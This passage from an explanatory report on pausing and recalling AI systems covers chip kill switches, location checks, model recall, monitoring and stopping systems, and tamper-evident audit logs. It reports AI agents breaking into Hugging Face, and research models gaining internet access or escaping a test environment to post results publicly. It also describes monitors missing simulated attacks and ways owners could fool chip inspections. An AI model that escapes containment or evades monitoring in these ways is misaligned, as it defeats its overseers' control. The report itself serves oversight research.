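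If a chip stops working when it can't confirm that it is in a permitted location, the location check becomes a kind of licence. Whoever runs the landmarks can then disable a chip by not answering its requests. Petrie and colleagues propose that chips send these requests anonymously and accept answers from landmarks in several countries, so that no single government can single out a particular owner.

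In the United States, location verification is the mechanism closest to becoming law. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, is meant to stop the smuggling of advanced AI chips to China. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Foster has an interest in the tracking being feasible, but his account fits Ansari's judgement that the software version needs engineering work and no new research.

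In mid-November 2026 the Chip Security Act was one of three chip security bills that the Senate might add to the annual defence bill, whose final text was due in December. Its requirements are looser than the argument over tracking suggests. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that a House committee passed in March. It gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism", which can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure such as a periodic on-site audit. The Act could therefore become law without any change to chip hardware. Rehman, who has no legal background, objects that owners could move chips before an inspection they expect. The committee's text also covers only chips that are exported or transferred abroad, so it would leave out those in American data centres. The Act would create an option to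 audit, which a government could later use to decide where to direct a pause.

### Limits on large clusters

Limits on the links between chips target large training runs, which depend on fast communication. Under RAND's "fixed set" design, each chip communicates at full speed only with a group of chips authorised in advance. Ansari describes a related proposal, from a U.S. government request for comment, to limit traffic outside the group to less than 1 gigabyte per second.

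Suppose the chips in two such groups train one model together, and each round of updates is 2,000 gigabytes. At 1 gigabyte per second, every exchange would take 2,000 seconds, or about 33 minutes. A link a hundred times faster would take 20 seconds. If the groups had to exchange everything after each step, the limit would make the joint run impractically slow.

They no longer have to. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* cites 2025 work in which Google DeepMind trained models with about a hundredth of the usual communication and got similar results. In the example, this would bring the exchange over the slow link back to 20 seconds. Start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds, according to Ansari. These models are small by the standards of the leading companies, but the trend suggests that a cluster limit designed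 today may stop working while the chips are still in use. Nobody has published a figure for the bandwidth that would stop the largest training runs without blocking ordinary scientific computing.

Cluster limits are also much less useful against a model that is already trained. Running a copy takes far fewer chips than training the model, and separate copies hardly need to communicate.

A permanent limit on links is an active control, because it prevents large legitimate jobs from the first day. The idle version leaves the links at full speed until someone orders a reduction. A data-centre operator can approximate this with its existing network equipment, without new chips. Inspectors would then need to check that nobody had reconnected the cables, and the operator would have to cooperate or answer to an authority that could compel it.

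### Rules that can change

A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, is a design with updatable rules, which are meant to keep it from becoming obsolete. It seals the AI chip and its memory in a tamper-resistant enclosure with a smaller "guarantee processor". Everything that enters or leaves the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor, which can encrypt data and sign statements about the work. It can also block an operation if its owner or a government has set it up to do so.

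Guarantee processors could, for example, verify or enforce a limit on the size of training runs. Each processor counts the operations that went into an intermediate result and attaches a signed receipt, and the next processor adds its own count. If three chips contributed 2, 3 and 5 units, the final receipt can certify that the model took fewer than 12, without revealing the exact figure or anything else about the training. To enforce the limit, the processors would block any step that took the total over it. If researchers later found ways to train a dangerous model with half the computing, the authorities could halve the limit by issuing new firmware.

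Petrie and colleagues describe three ways to set the device up. It can be limited to verifying claims that the owner chooses to make, which gives governments no new means of coercion, so it counts as idle. It can let owners bind themselves to a rule that they cannot cancel for a fixed period. Or it can enforce rules that somebody else sets. The third version might require an update every three months and block the chip if none arrived, which would make it a three-month operating licence. An authority that needed to act sooner could shorten the interval, but the change would first have to reach the chip.

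Binding commitments are the most interesting of these for a pause between rivals, since each country could restrict its own chips on condition that the other did the same. In a simple game-theory model by Petrie and colleagues, such an agreement is stable if inspectors detect cheating early enough that the cheater has at most a 75 per cent chance of winning the race, if both sides think an uncontrolled race carries at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, and if neither values winning at more than about 1.5 times the existing balance. If losing and catastrophe are both worth nothing and keeping the agreement is worth 1, cheating at these thresholds is worth 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5, or about 1.01, which is almost exactly break-even. Chips can't change how much a country values winning, and a country that valued it at ten times the existing balance would cheat unless detection was very fast.

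This flexibility makes it hard to promise that an intervention option will stay unused, because a firmware update could turn a device that only verifies into one that enforces. The original plan for flexHEGs was to permanently rule out certain updates, so that nobody could add a kill switch. Petrie and colleagues now doubt that this is feasible, because somebody would have to define a "kill switch" precisely enough for an unchangeable layer of firmware to recognise one. They think the best way to preserve the spirit of the plan is to leave out forced updates. An owner could then decline any update that added a switch, but a government could not count on installing one in an emergency.

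Chip-level controls also have limits that no processor design can remove. A chip searching for security flaws does the same arithmetic whether its user intends to repair them or exploit them. Developers could also partly evade a limit on model size by combining several smaller models into one system.

Progress towards a working device has been slow. The LessWrong post *can hardware save us from software* mentions an early prototype demonstrated in November 2024, the same month two funders gave about $4 million to flexHEG projects. No flexHEG projects were active at the time of the post. The post attributes this to weak incentives, since hardware security costs a lot and brings in little revenue. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) considers cheaper options, including adding hardware to finished servers, writing new firmware for existing chips,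 and using the network card as the guarantee processor. Any of these could be ready sooner than a new chip, but with weaker protection against tampering.

### How ready the mechanisms are

Barnett and colleagues distinguish three activities a government might want to restrict: training, inference and post-training, which is the further training that turns a raw model into a useful product. It could restrict training by limiting total computing, for example. They write that if a dangerous model already exists, such limits matter less and the government has to focus on inference. They think it would be fairly straightforward to shut down a model confined to data centres, but they aren't sure it is technically possible to shut down one that has spread across personal computers.

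They grade readiness as high, medium or low, with medium for measures that still need significant effort. In April 2026, Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms on a finer scale. The table compares the two assessments for the mechanisms discussed here.

| Mechanism | Idle until used? | Works if the owner resists? | Barnett and colleagues (2025) | Ansari (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kill switches and link limits run by the data centre | Yes | No, unless officials control the site | High | Near-term for link limits |
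| Operating licence in the chip | No | Yes, after it expires | Low | Needs research and development |
| Location reporting | Yes | It shows only that a reply is missing | Low | Near-term in software; tamper-resistant hardware needs research |
| Link limits in the chip | Only if somebody orders them later | Partly | Low | Speculative |
| Updatable rules | Only if the device just verifies | Yes, with forced updates | Low | Needs research and development |

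Barnett and colleagues also gave a medium grade to chips that can run models but not train them efficiently. Such chips would let a government pause training while existing services continued, but they would restrict their owners permanently.

The proposals differ most on licences. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* describes offline licensing as easy and achievable within a year, but it means a firmware update for existing chips, which it rates as having low resistance to tampering. Ansari expects years of work on a version that can resist a government with physical access to the chip. Both estimates can be right, and a government's choice between the two versions depends on whom it expects to disobey.

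Lennart Heim, who studies computing power as a tool of AI policy, has contributed to both the proposals and the doubts about them. He co-wrote RAND's 2024 report. With Girish Sastry and others, he also co-wrote *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which, as Ansari reports, called remote enforcement through hardware "highly speculative" and "unproven". In work on cloud companies, Heim and colleagues found that these companies could readily suspend a customer or refuse a job, since they already do so. But they could not at the time check in detail what a customer was computing without looking at the customer's code or data. On this account, the practical way to pause computing is through the company that runs the data centre, with the chip at most supporting it.

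Petrie and colleagues reply that commercial demand is already producing the missing parts. Customers want to keep their models and data secret, so chip makers are adding encryption and signed reports. In 2025 these features did not yet work across several chips at once, but Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would support this. The argument is persuasive for verification, which customers will pay for, but weaker for off switches, because they don't help customers keep secrets.

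Ansari instead argues that the chips in a pause agreement need only be tamper-evident, not impossible to break into. Inspectors could then see whether somebody had tried, much as nuclear inspectors rely on seals and cameras. CNAS also thought tamper evidence would be enough wherever people could occasionally inspect the hardware. It would not help against a country that expelled the inspectors, or in an emergency that ended before their next visit.

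Host-level controls also have gaps, because a customer can move to a host in another country, and a company that owns its data centre has no host to suspend it. Heim's preferred route is therefore strongest for computing rented within one country, and the argument for switches in chips depends on the other situations.

### How many chips a switch would reach

Even a perfect mechanism does nothing to the chips that people already own. Suppose the world's stock of AI chips doubles every year and every new chip carries the switch. After two years the stock is four times as large, and the original quarter has no switch, so coverage is 75 per cent if nobody retires any chips. In general:

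coverage = 1 − 1 ÷ *g*ᵗ

Here *g* is the factor by which the stock grows each year and *t* is the number of years since the first equipped chips.

Forecasters have expected actual growth to be faster. Barnett and colleagues cite a 2025 forecast that AI computing capacity would grow tenfold in two years, and others that imply a hundredfold increase by 2030. These figures measure capacity rather than the number of chips, which is appropriate here because a new chip does more work than an old one.

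| Growth of capacity | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every year | 50% | 75% | 88% |
| Hundredfold in five years | 60% | 84% | 94% |
| Tenfold in two years | 68% | 90% | 97% |

Once the stock of chips has grown tenfold, 90 per cent of it may have switches, but the tenth without them is every chip that existed at the start. Those chips remain usable until their owners retire them, and better methods make them more useful. If the computing needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months, the estimate that Carlsmith uses, the unequipped chips could do eight times as much after two years.

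Delay would greatly increase the amount of computing capacity without switches. If capacity grows tenfold every two years and the hardware takes 18 months to develop, CNAS's shortest estimate, the unequipped stock would be 5.6 times today's before the first switch shipped. After four years, CNAS's longest estimate, it would be a hundred times today's, if growth could continue at that pace. Rushing is also risky, because a hasty design would go into most of the world's computing capacity within two years.

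One way to keep the remainder from growing is to stop making chips for a while. Barnett and colleagues call this a Chip Production Moratorium. They consider it feasible because advanced chips come from a few dozen expensive and fragile factories, and rival countries could verify for themselves that these had closed. Some of the means may already exist. ASML, the Dutch company that is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, can disable them remotely, according to *Building the Pause Button*, a page by PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt. This ability is mainly meant to keep an invader of Taiwan from using the machines. Disabling them would stop the supply of new chips but leave existing ones running.

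For existing chips, PauseAI recommends new firmware that requires a licence. Governments would first list every company and data centre that has AI chips, then get them to install the firmware. The update could reach most chips in use far sooner than new hardware could, if owners agreed to install it and did not remove it later. If a government expects some owners to refuse, it needs the list even more than the firmware, because it will have to visit their buildings.

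## Recalling a model: controls at the developer and the host

A developer can remotely withdraw a model that it runs as an online service. Customers never hold the model's weights. They send each request over the internet, usually through an API (an interface that lets one program use another), and the developer's computers send back an answer. The developer can therefore change what customers get from one request to the next by refusing a request, delaying it, passing it to an older model or removing a tool, such as web browsing, that the model would have used.

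Any company that sells access to a model already has some ability to recall it, so recall needs much less new engineering than a switch in a chip. It is harder to prepare for the people outside the company who are involved, including customers who depend on the model, hosts that run copies of it and anyone who has obtained the weights.

### Measures short of a shutdown

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes what a developer can do when a model turns out to be dangerous after release. The approach comes from cybersecurity, where teams plan their response to a break-in before it happens. The paper defines a deployment correction as any restriction the developer then places on the model, and sorts these corrections into five kinds.

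| Kind of measure | Examples | Who feels it |
|---|---|---|
| Restrictions on users | Block certain people, or admit only approved ones | Whoever loses access |
| Limits on frequency | Cap the number of prompts per hour | Mostly heavy users, including agents |
| Limits on capabilities | Filter dangerous outputs, shorten the text that the model can consider at once, stop customers from training it further | Anyone who needs the missing feature |
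| Limits on uses | Ban high-stakes applications, stop the model from using outside tools | Customers in those lines of business |
| Shutdown | Withdraw the model, cut the power to its machines or destroy it | Everyone |

One of their invented cases combines two of these measures. A company raises its cap on prompts per hour, which makes autonomous agents practical for the first time. Some people use the agents to destabilise a small country's government, and others to steal trade secrets about computer chips. The company brings back the old cap for everyone except customers it approved in advance, such as emergency services and energy companies. Ordinary users can still ask the model questions, but the agents keep running out of prompts. Several months later, after identifying the culprits, the company lifts the cap.

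Approving customers in advance limits the damage in this scenario. A company that starts looking for the hospitals among its customers during an emergency will probably miss some. The list of approved customers is itself a latent option, and it takes little effort to maintain.

A cap on prompts also works only if the company knows who its customers are. Suppose an attack takes 600 prompts and each account may send 20 an hour. The attack would take 30 hours from one account, but an attacker with 30 accounts could finish in one hour.

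Rolling back to an earlier version is often the least disruptive correction, because customers keep a working model. It fixes faults that an update introduced, but does much less about abilities the model had all along and users discovered later, for instance by connecting it to new tools. The earlier version may have the same abilities, so O'Brien and colleagues allow for withdrawing several versions at once.

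They also recommend that developers write deployment corrections into their contracts. Otherwise, a customer whose product stops working could reasonably claim that the developer broke its promise, and the developer's lawyers might delay a correction that its engineers could make in minutes.

### What a cloud host can add

Cloud hosts offer developers' models to their own customers, as Amazon, Google and Microsoft do with Anthropic's Claude. Where a host holds a copy of the weights, the developer can't complete a recall alone. Blocking a dangerous customer also achieves little if that customer can still use the model through a host. O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to take particular care over these hosting arrangements and to have their partners and computing providers adopt the same tools and procedures.

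Hosts also rent out chips on which customers run whatever they like. Suspending a customer's account is one of the few measures that work even against a published model, if the person running it rents the chips.

Suspension is much more effective if the host knows its customers. Without identity checks, a suspended customer can return with just another email address and another credit card. Banks have to check who is opening an account, and a host could do the same, recording who owns a company, who controls it and who pays. The host would then have a chance of recognising the same people if they returned under a new name.

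A developer that serves its own model can read customers' prompts, while a host that rents out chips sees mainly who is paying and how much computing they use. Both may be unable to tell who is using a product built on the model. O'Brien and colleagues describe these users as harder to identify than paying customers. If one of a chat app's million users is planning an attack, the developer may have to choose between cutting off the whole app and doing nothing. The app's owner could identify that user for the developer, but only if it keeps the records and agrees to share them.

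A host could also stop a developer that was unwilling or unable to stop itself. But a large developer may be the host's biggest customer, which gives the host a strong reason to wait for somebody else to act.

### When the weights are out

O'Brien and colleagues limit their proposals to models that a developer serves through an interface, because the restrictions are "largely unenforceable" for open models. A downloaded model runs without contacting its developer, so the developer cannot block requests to it. Whoever downloads the model can also train it further, which may stop it from refusing dangerous requests. If 10,000 people have downloaded a model and 99 per cent of them delete it when the developer asks, 100 people still have copies they can share.

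Theft has the same effect as publication, and a stolen model can also force the recall of a different one. In another of their cases, somebody leaks the weights of Company B's best model. People use the leaked model to find ways past the filters on Company C's more capable model, which starts giving out dangerous biological information faster than Company C can repair the filters. Company C considers keeping its model available to approved customers, but attackers could use the leaked model to break into those customers' accounts, so it withdraws its own model from everyone. Before restoring service, it trains its detection systems against a copy of the leaked model.

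A developer that intends to publish a model's weights can temporarily keep the ability to recall the model by first offering it only through its own service. If serious problems usually appear within six months, waiting that long before publishing lets the developer find most of them while recall is still possible. The wait restricts people who want to run or modify the model themselves, and it gives no protection against problems that appear after the weights are published.

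### Noticing and stopping

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents worked together, was mainly a failure of monitoring. The attack involved compromised accounts at four services, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI ran the agents itself and had no customers to consult, so it could presumably have stopped them quickly if its staff had known what the agents were doing. But at the time it did not monitor every run in which a model could use tools. Axios reports that, according to OpenAI, its newer monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI made that claim already knowing what the attack looked like, and the system may well be slower to recognise an unfamiliar one.

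Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running in research jobs that could execute code or reach the internet, then reviewed the jobs one at a time. It also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training rewards its successes, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) set out a new procedure on 18 August:

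1. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity continuously and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators.
2. The system aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of picking up worrying activity.
3. If the model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams.
4. Those teams must pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

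The last step makes pausing the default when an engineer can't work out what an agent is doing. The engineer can then stop even an expensive run without further justification.

However, OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing as the activity being monitored. This monitoring runs whether or not anything goes wrong, so being ready to stop a model takes far more resources than the switch alone.

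On 20 September, a research model in a restricted training environment gained limited internet access and used it to get help from an outside chatbot. An alert followed within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours before somebody stopped it by hand. The Chinese journalist 罗 (2026) reports in *小螺号｜OpenAI呼吁“踩刹车”背后* that the team was confused for a time about whether to pause. Earlier attempts of the same kind had escaped the monitoring, and a separate network monitor did not cover that training environment.

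In November OpenAI announced a central stopping system for its research computers. OpenAI's *Control Room* says the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 explains how in *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026). The monitoring system sends Control Room the identity of the job to stop. When the job next asks the model for output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses if it does not. The delay comes from a cache, a temporary store of recent permissions, and OpenAI is trying to eliminate it. If Control Room breaks down or somebody tampers with it, the software refuses every request until the system works again.

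Control Room therefore resembles an operating licence that lasts a few seconds, and it too is in active use. This matters less than it would for a chip, because one company both issues the permissions and runs the jobs, and a breakdown interrupts only its own research. The 35-second figure covers only research. OpenAI has separate procedures for its public services, so the figure does not show how quickly the company could withdraw a model from ChatGPT.

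| Step | OpenAI's current procedure | 20 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Alert within 30 minutes of the system picking up the activity | Alert within 15 minutes |
| Decide | Up to 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm | Acknowledged after 3 minutes, then confusion |
| Stop | Up to 35 seconds | Automatic shutdown failed; stopped by hand after another 2.5 hours |

If noticing and deciding each take their full 30 minutes, the stop itself takes only about 1 per cent of the total time, so making it instant would hardly help. Even an hour can be too long. OpenAI reports another incident, in which a model was supposed to share its results only on the company's internal chat. Earlier models had given up, but this one spent an hour finding a way out of its test environment and then posted the results publicly.

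Automation can remove most of the time it takes to decide. By November, OpenAI's system automatically paused a research model if the model reached the internet, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). O'Brien and colleagues had recommended automatic triggers for fast-developing failures and manual ones for dangers that monitoring misses or that need careful thought.

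No trigger helps if the monitoring misses the danger, and Anthropic's tests suggest that this could happen often. Axios reports that the company ran 40 specially designed simulated attacks past its monitoring, ten times each. The monitoring missed 20 of the attacks every time and caught only eight every time. The tests appeared in a report on Claude Opus 4.6, which newer models have since overtaken, and deliberately difficult attacks are a poor guide to how often ordinary misbehaviour gets through. The results still show that a company could be well equipped to recall a model and not know that it needed to.

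### Pausing before release

The incident of 20 September led to a much longer pause. OpenAI suspended training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until 1 October, and said it would resume only after checking its repairs and making further attempts to break its own safeguards. Stopping the job should have taken seconds, but the repairs and testing took eleven days, so anyone planning for a pause should expect to spend most of it preparing to restart.

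OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that the company had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI may have lost sales through the delay, but it didn't break anyone's product, as a recall after release could have.

Checks before release can therefore achieve some of what a recall would, far more easily. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divides a model's life into research, use by employees and public release, and the company now requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* goes further and says developers should have to document the safety of any advanced reinforcement-learning run before continuing it.

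These controls are mostly rules that a company sets for itself. In its Preparedness Framework, a policy on dangerous capabilities, OpenAI promises to "halt further development" of a model that reaches the critical level of risk until the company has specified adequate safeguards. Fortune (2026) describes the promise as voluntary, although EU law requires leading developers to adopt a policy of this kind. On 7 August OpenAI concluded that its Astra models might have reached that level in cybersecurity. It tightened security and kept its largest planned training run on hold, but continued training on a smaller scale. Whether it kept its promise depends on whether the new safeguards were adequate, which OpenAI itself judged.

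### Dependence and safe fallback

Recalling a public model mainly harms the people who have come to rely on it. O'Brien and colleagues warn that a shutdown could break customers' applications and, in some industries, lead to deaths. Early withdrawals were easier because hardly anybody had had time to build anything on the models. Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of its offensive remarks, and Meta withdrew Galactica, which was meant for scientists but made things up, after three days.

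Two episodes involving GPT-4o, for a long time the main model in ChatGPT, show that timing affects how easily a developer can withdraw a model. In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made the model flatter users and endorse their bad ideas. The company restored the previous version within days, and because users already knew that version, the rollback caused little trouble. That August, OpenAI introduced GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu. Many users were upset, including some who had treated the older model as a companion, and the company soon brought it back for paying customers. Although OpenAI did not remove GPT-4o in response to an emergency, a company that recalled a popular model for safety reasons would probably face the same pressure to restore it.

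A safe fallback is a plan to switch users to a weaker but more trustworthy system when a model has to stop. Suppose a bank uses an advanced model to detect cyberattacks, and the developer discovers that copies of the model are helping the attackers. The developer sends the bank's requests to an older model, with the instructions rewritten to suit it, and the bank puts more human analysts on duty to make up for the weaker model. The developer and the bank have rehearsed the switch, and they reverse it once the developer has found and fixed the fault. Hospitals prepare for power cuts in much the same way, with backup generators that they test regularly.

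A fallback also changes how much evidence justifies a shutdown. In a simple model, stopping is worthwhile when:

*q* × *D* > *S*

Here *q* is the chance that the danger is real, *D* is the harm a shutdown would prevent, and *S* is the harm it would do to users. If *D* is 1,000 units and *S* is 100, the developer should stop the model once *q* exceeds 10 per cent. If a fallback reduces *S* to 20, the threshold drops to 2 per cent. The developer can then act on a much weaker warning, and a false alarm does a fifth as much harm.

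The weaker model has to be free of the fault that caused the recall. If the danger came from a new ability, an older model is likely to be safer. If it came from training data or methods that both models share, the older one may have the same problem. A model from another company avoids some shared faults, but that company may not have enough spare computing capacity. If three developers each serve a third of the market and one withdraws its model, the other two each suddenly need 50 per cent more capacity, assuming its customers divide evenly between them. For the most critical uses, the fallback may have to be a manual procedure, which works only if people still practise it.

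Developers have weak reasons to pay for these measures. A company that withdraws a model risks losing customers to a less cautious competitor, and much of the harm it prevents would have fallen on other people. O'Brien and colleagues suggest regulatory oversight, industry standards or financial incentives to make up for this. A rule that every developer serving critical customers must maintain a fallback would spread the cost across competitors. But the first to withdraw a model would still lose business, so developers would still be tempted to wait.

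### Keeping the weights

After withdrawing a model, a developer should normally keep its weights so that it can restore the service if the alarm was false or the fault turns out to be easy to repair. If it deletes the only copies, the recall becomes permanent, and customers who depended on the model's particular behaviour can't get it back. O'Brien and colleagues list destroying a model among the forms of shutdown, but they also expect developers to repair models, restore service and look for the root cause after an incident, most of which is impossible once the model is deleted.

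Investigators need the weights even if nobody intends to offer the model again, because logs record only what the model did. With the weights, they can run the model under new conditions to see what else it would have done. They can check whether the behaviour recurs, whether a proposed repair prevents it, and whether a related model behaves the same way. They also need the developer's records to know exactly which version was running.

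A recalled model's weights are easy to store. A trillion parameters, at two bytes each, take up two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Security is a better reason to hesitate about keeping them, because a thief who copied the drive could run the model without anyone being able to stop it. A developer can lower the risk by encrypting the weights, keeping them offline and dividing the key among several people. For an exceptionally dangerous model, the risk of theft might still outweigh everything investigators could learn, and destroying the weights would then be better.

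The model that got online on 20 September is a good example of a model worth keeping. OpenAI decided not to resume its training and planned a new run with additional work on alignment. Researchers could test whether that work makes a difference by putting the old model and its replacement in the same situation and comparing what they do, but only if they still have the old model.

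## Keeping a later audit possible: tamper-evident records

A developer that has no way to pause its models in June can build one by December, but it can't record its June training runs after the fact. In Arrow and Fisher's terms, failing to record is the irreversible step, even though it looks like inaction.

Auditors also need a reason to trust the records. A company under investigation may want to change an embarrassing entry, and an ordinary file shows no sign of the change. Cryptography can make such changes detectable with very little computation.

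### Hashes, chained logs and Merkle trees

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns a file of any size, even a whole model, into 32 bytes. The same file always produces the same fingerprint, and changing one letter produces a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same fingerprint, so a developer can give a regulator a fingerprint today and keep the file secret. If the regulator asks for the file in three years, only the original will match.

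A chained log does the same for a series of entries. Suppose a developer logs "run started" on Monday, "safety filter removed" on Tuesday and "run finished" on Wednesday, and computes each day's fingerprint from that day's entry and the previous day's fingerprint. If somebody later deletes Tuesday's entry, Wednesday's fingerprint no longer matches the one computed from the remaining entries. The developer could hide the deletion by recomputing the whole chain, so the method works only if an outsider already has a copy of Wednesday's original fingerprint.

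Checking a chain takes every entry in it, which is slow for a long log and reveals everything to the auditor. A Merkle tree avoids both problems. With eight entries, the developer computes a fingerprint for each, joins them in pairs and computes a fingerprint for each pair. That leaves four fingerprints, then two, then a single one called the root, which the developer gives to an outsider. To prove later that entry 3 was in the log, the developer hands over:

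- entry 3 itself
- the fingerprint of entry 4
- the joint fingerprint of entries 1 and 2
- the joint fingerprint of entries 5 to 8

The auditor recomputes the root from these without seeing the other seven entries. In general:

extra fingerprints needed = log₂(number of entries)

A log of about a million entries needs 20 extra fingerprints, or 640 bytes.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) uses a Merkle tree to check which model answered a customer's question. The provider commits to the intermediate results of the calculation, then reveals only a few of them, along randomly chosen paths from the answer back to the question. A complete cryptographic proof can take hundreds of seconds per question for a model with billions of parameters.

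### Certificate Transparency

The web already depends on public logs of this kind. When a browser connects to a website, it checks a certificate, a signed statement that a particular encryption key belongs to that site. Companies called certificate authorities issue these statements. A careless or dishonest authority can give an attacker a certificate for a site the attacker doesn't control, which could help the attacker impersonate it.

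Certificate Transparency is a system of public logs where authorities publish the certificates they issue. Under *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021), a draft from the IETF, which sets internet standards, anyone can watch the logs, and anyone who holds a log's signed receipt for a certificate can demand proof that the log contains it. Merkle trees also let a log's operator prove that today's version contains everything in yesterday's. If an operator shows different versions to different people, those people can discover this by comparing the roots of the trees, as an earlier draft by Ben Laurie points out.

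Such a log doesn't ensure that anyone notices a mistake quickly, as an error by the certificate authority Fina shows. Between February 2024 and August 2025, Fina issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1, an internet address used by the network company Cloudflare, without Cloudflare's permission. Fina blamed an error during internal testing and said it had published the certificates in the public logs as usual, according to iTnews' *Cert authority issued multiple rogue TLS credentials for Cloudflare DNS*. But people alerted Cloudflare only around the start of September 2025, according to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025). Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had exploited the error.

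The first of those certificates had existed for about a year and a half. The logs preserved the evidence, but somebody still had to notice it. This problem would probably be worse for AI, because most training records are confidential, so volunteers can't browse them. A government that wants the records read will have to pay people to read them.

### How many records to check

Auditors rarely need to read a whole log. If 1 per cent of the records are false, a randomly chosen record is genuine 99 per cent of the time. The chance that *n* random records are all genuine is 0.99ⁿ, which falls just below 5 per cent when *n* is 299. A sample of 299 records therefore finds at least one false record with 95 per cent probability. In general:

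sample size = ln(1 − confidence) ÷ ln(1 − share of false records)

If 1 per cent of the records are false, an auditor who checks 299 at random has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one, whether the log contains a million entries or a billion. If 0.1 per cent are false, the auditor needs to check 2,995 for the same chance. If only one record in a log of a million is false, the auditor needs to check 950,000. Sampling is therefore a good way to catch a company that routinely falsifies its records, but it is almost useless for finding a single false entry, even a decisive one.

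The auditor also has to choose the sample after the developer has handed over the root. A developer that knew the choice in advance could falsify every record outside the sample.

This calculation assumes that an auditor can recognise a false record on sight. A matching fingerprint proves only that nobody has changed the record since the developer made it, and the developer may have lied from the start. One remedy is to stop the people being audited from making the records themselves. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a platform that runs training jobs for engineers and produces a signed list of the model, data and settings. An auditor can compare the finished model with the fingerprints on the list. The engineers can't write the list themselves, but the auditor has to trust whoever runs the platform.

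### Shavit's scheme: records made by the chips

Yonadav Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed that the AI chips make the records. His scheme would let a government check whether anybody had used a large number of chips for a training run that broke agreed rules, such as a limit on total computing. It would work as follows:

1. Governments follow chips from the factory and keep a directory of who owns each one.
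2. At random moments, firmware on the chip briefly halts its work and copies the part of the model's weights in its memory to the owner's storage. It saves a fingerprint of the copy on the chip.
3. The owner keeps a transcript of each training run, containing the data in the order the model saw it, the settings and regular copies of the full weights. The inspectors receive only fingerprints of the transcript.
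4. The inspectors choose chips at random. They check each chip's serial number, read the stored fingerprints and look for signs of physical tampering.
5. For every fingerprint on those chips, the owner has to name the training run that produced it. Inside a group of computers that both sides trust, they rerun short segments of the transcript and check that the weights come out approximately the same.
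6. On the same computers, the inspectors test whether the run followed the rules.

The snapshots have to be taken at random times because an owner who knew when one was coming could load harmless weights just beforehand. Weights make good evidence because particular data and settings almost inevitably produce a particular set of millions of numbers. An owner who claims that the weights came from a different run has to invent a run that would produce them.

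Inspectors would need to examine only a few chips to detect a large forbidden run. Suppose an owner has 100,000 chips and uses 10,000 of them for a forbidden run lasting 30 days. If each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average, as in Shavit's examples, it has a 95 per cent chance of taking at least one during the run. A randomly chosen chip therefore has a 9.5 per cent chance of holding a snapshot from the run, and inspecting 24 chips gives a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one. If the run used only 100 chips, inspectors would have to examine about 2,400 for the same chance.

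Shavit also estimated how many inspectors worldwide monitoring would need. To catch a run of 10²⁵ operations among 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an Nvidia H100, inspectors would have to check about 232,000 chips a year. At 1,000 chips per inspector, this would take 232 people, fewer than the 280 inspectors the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. But the number of inspectors needed grows roughly in proportion to the world's stock of chips, so this 2023 estimate is probably too low for a run of that size today.

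The fifth step is the weakest, because an owner could try to construct a false transcript that produces the right weights. Researchers had already fooled earlier methods for checking transcripts, and Shavit's version is harder to secure because the owner knows the true transcript and may be willing to spend more on the forgery than on the training. He suggests making owners commit to their data and settings before training starts, so that they can't fit a false transcript to a snapshot that doesn't exist yet. This doesn't work well for reinforcement learning, which developers now rely on for their most capable models, because the model generates much of its own data during training.

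The firmware would also struggle to tell which jobs to record, because the same chips run other work, such as climate models. Until somebody solves this, Shavit would let owners exempt some of their chips, and inspectors could verify only the rest.

Even so, Shavit recommends starting early, since chips made before the firmware is ready may never be able to run it. An early start would also allow several rounds of finding and fixing security flaws. The scheme comes close to meeting the idleness condition, but each snapshot makes the chip wait, and every other chip in the training run may have to wait too. He expects developers to accept a 1 per cent overhead much more readily than a 20 per cent one.

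### Combining several kinds of record

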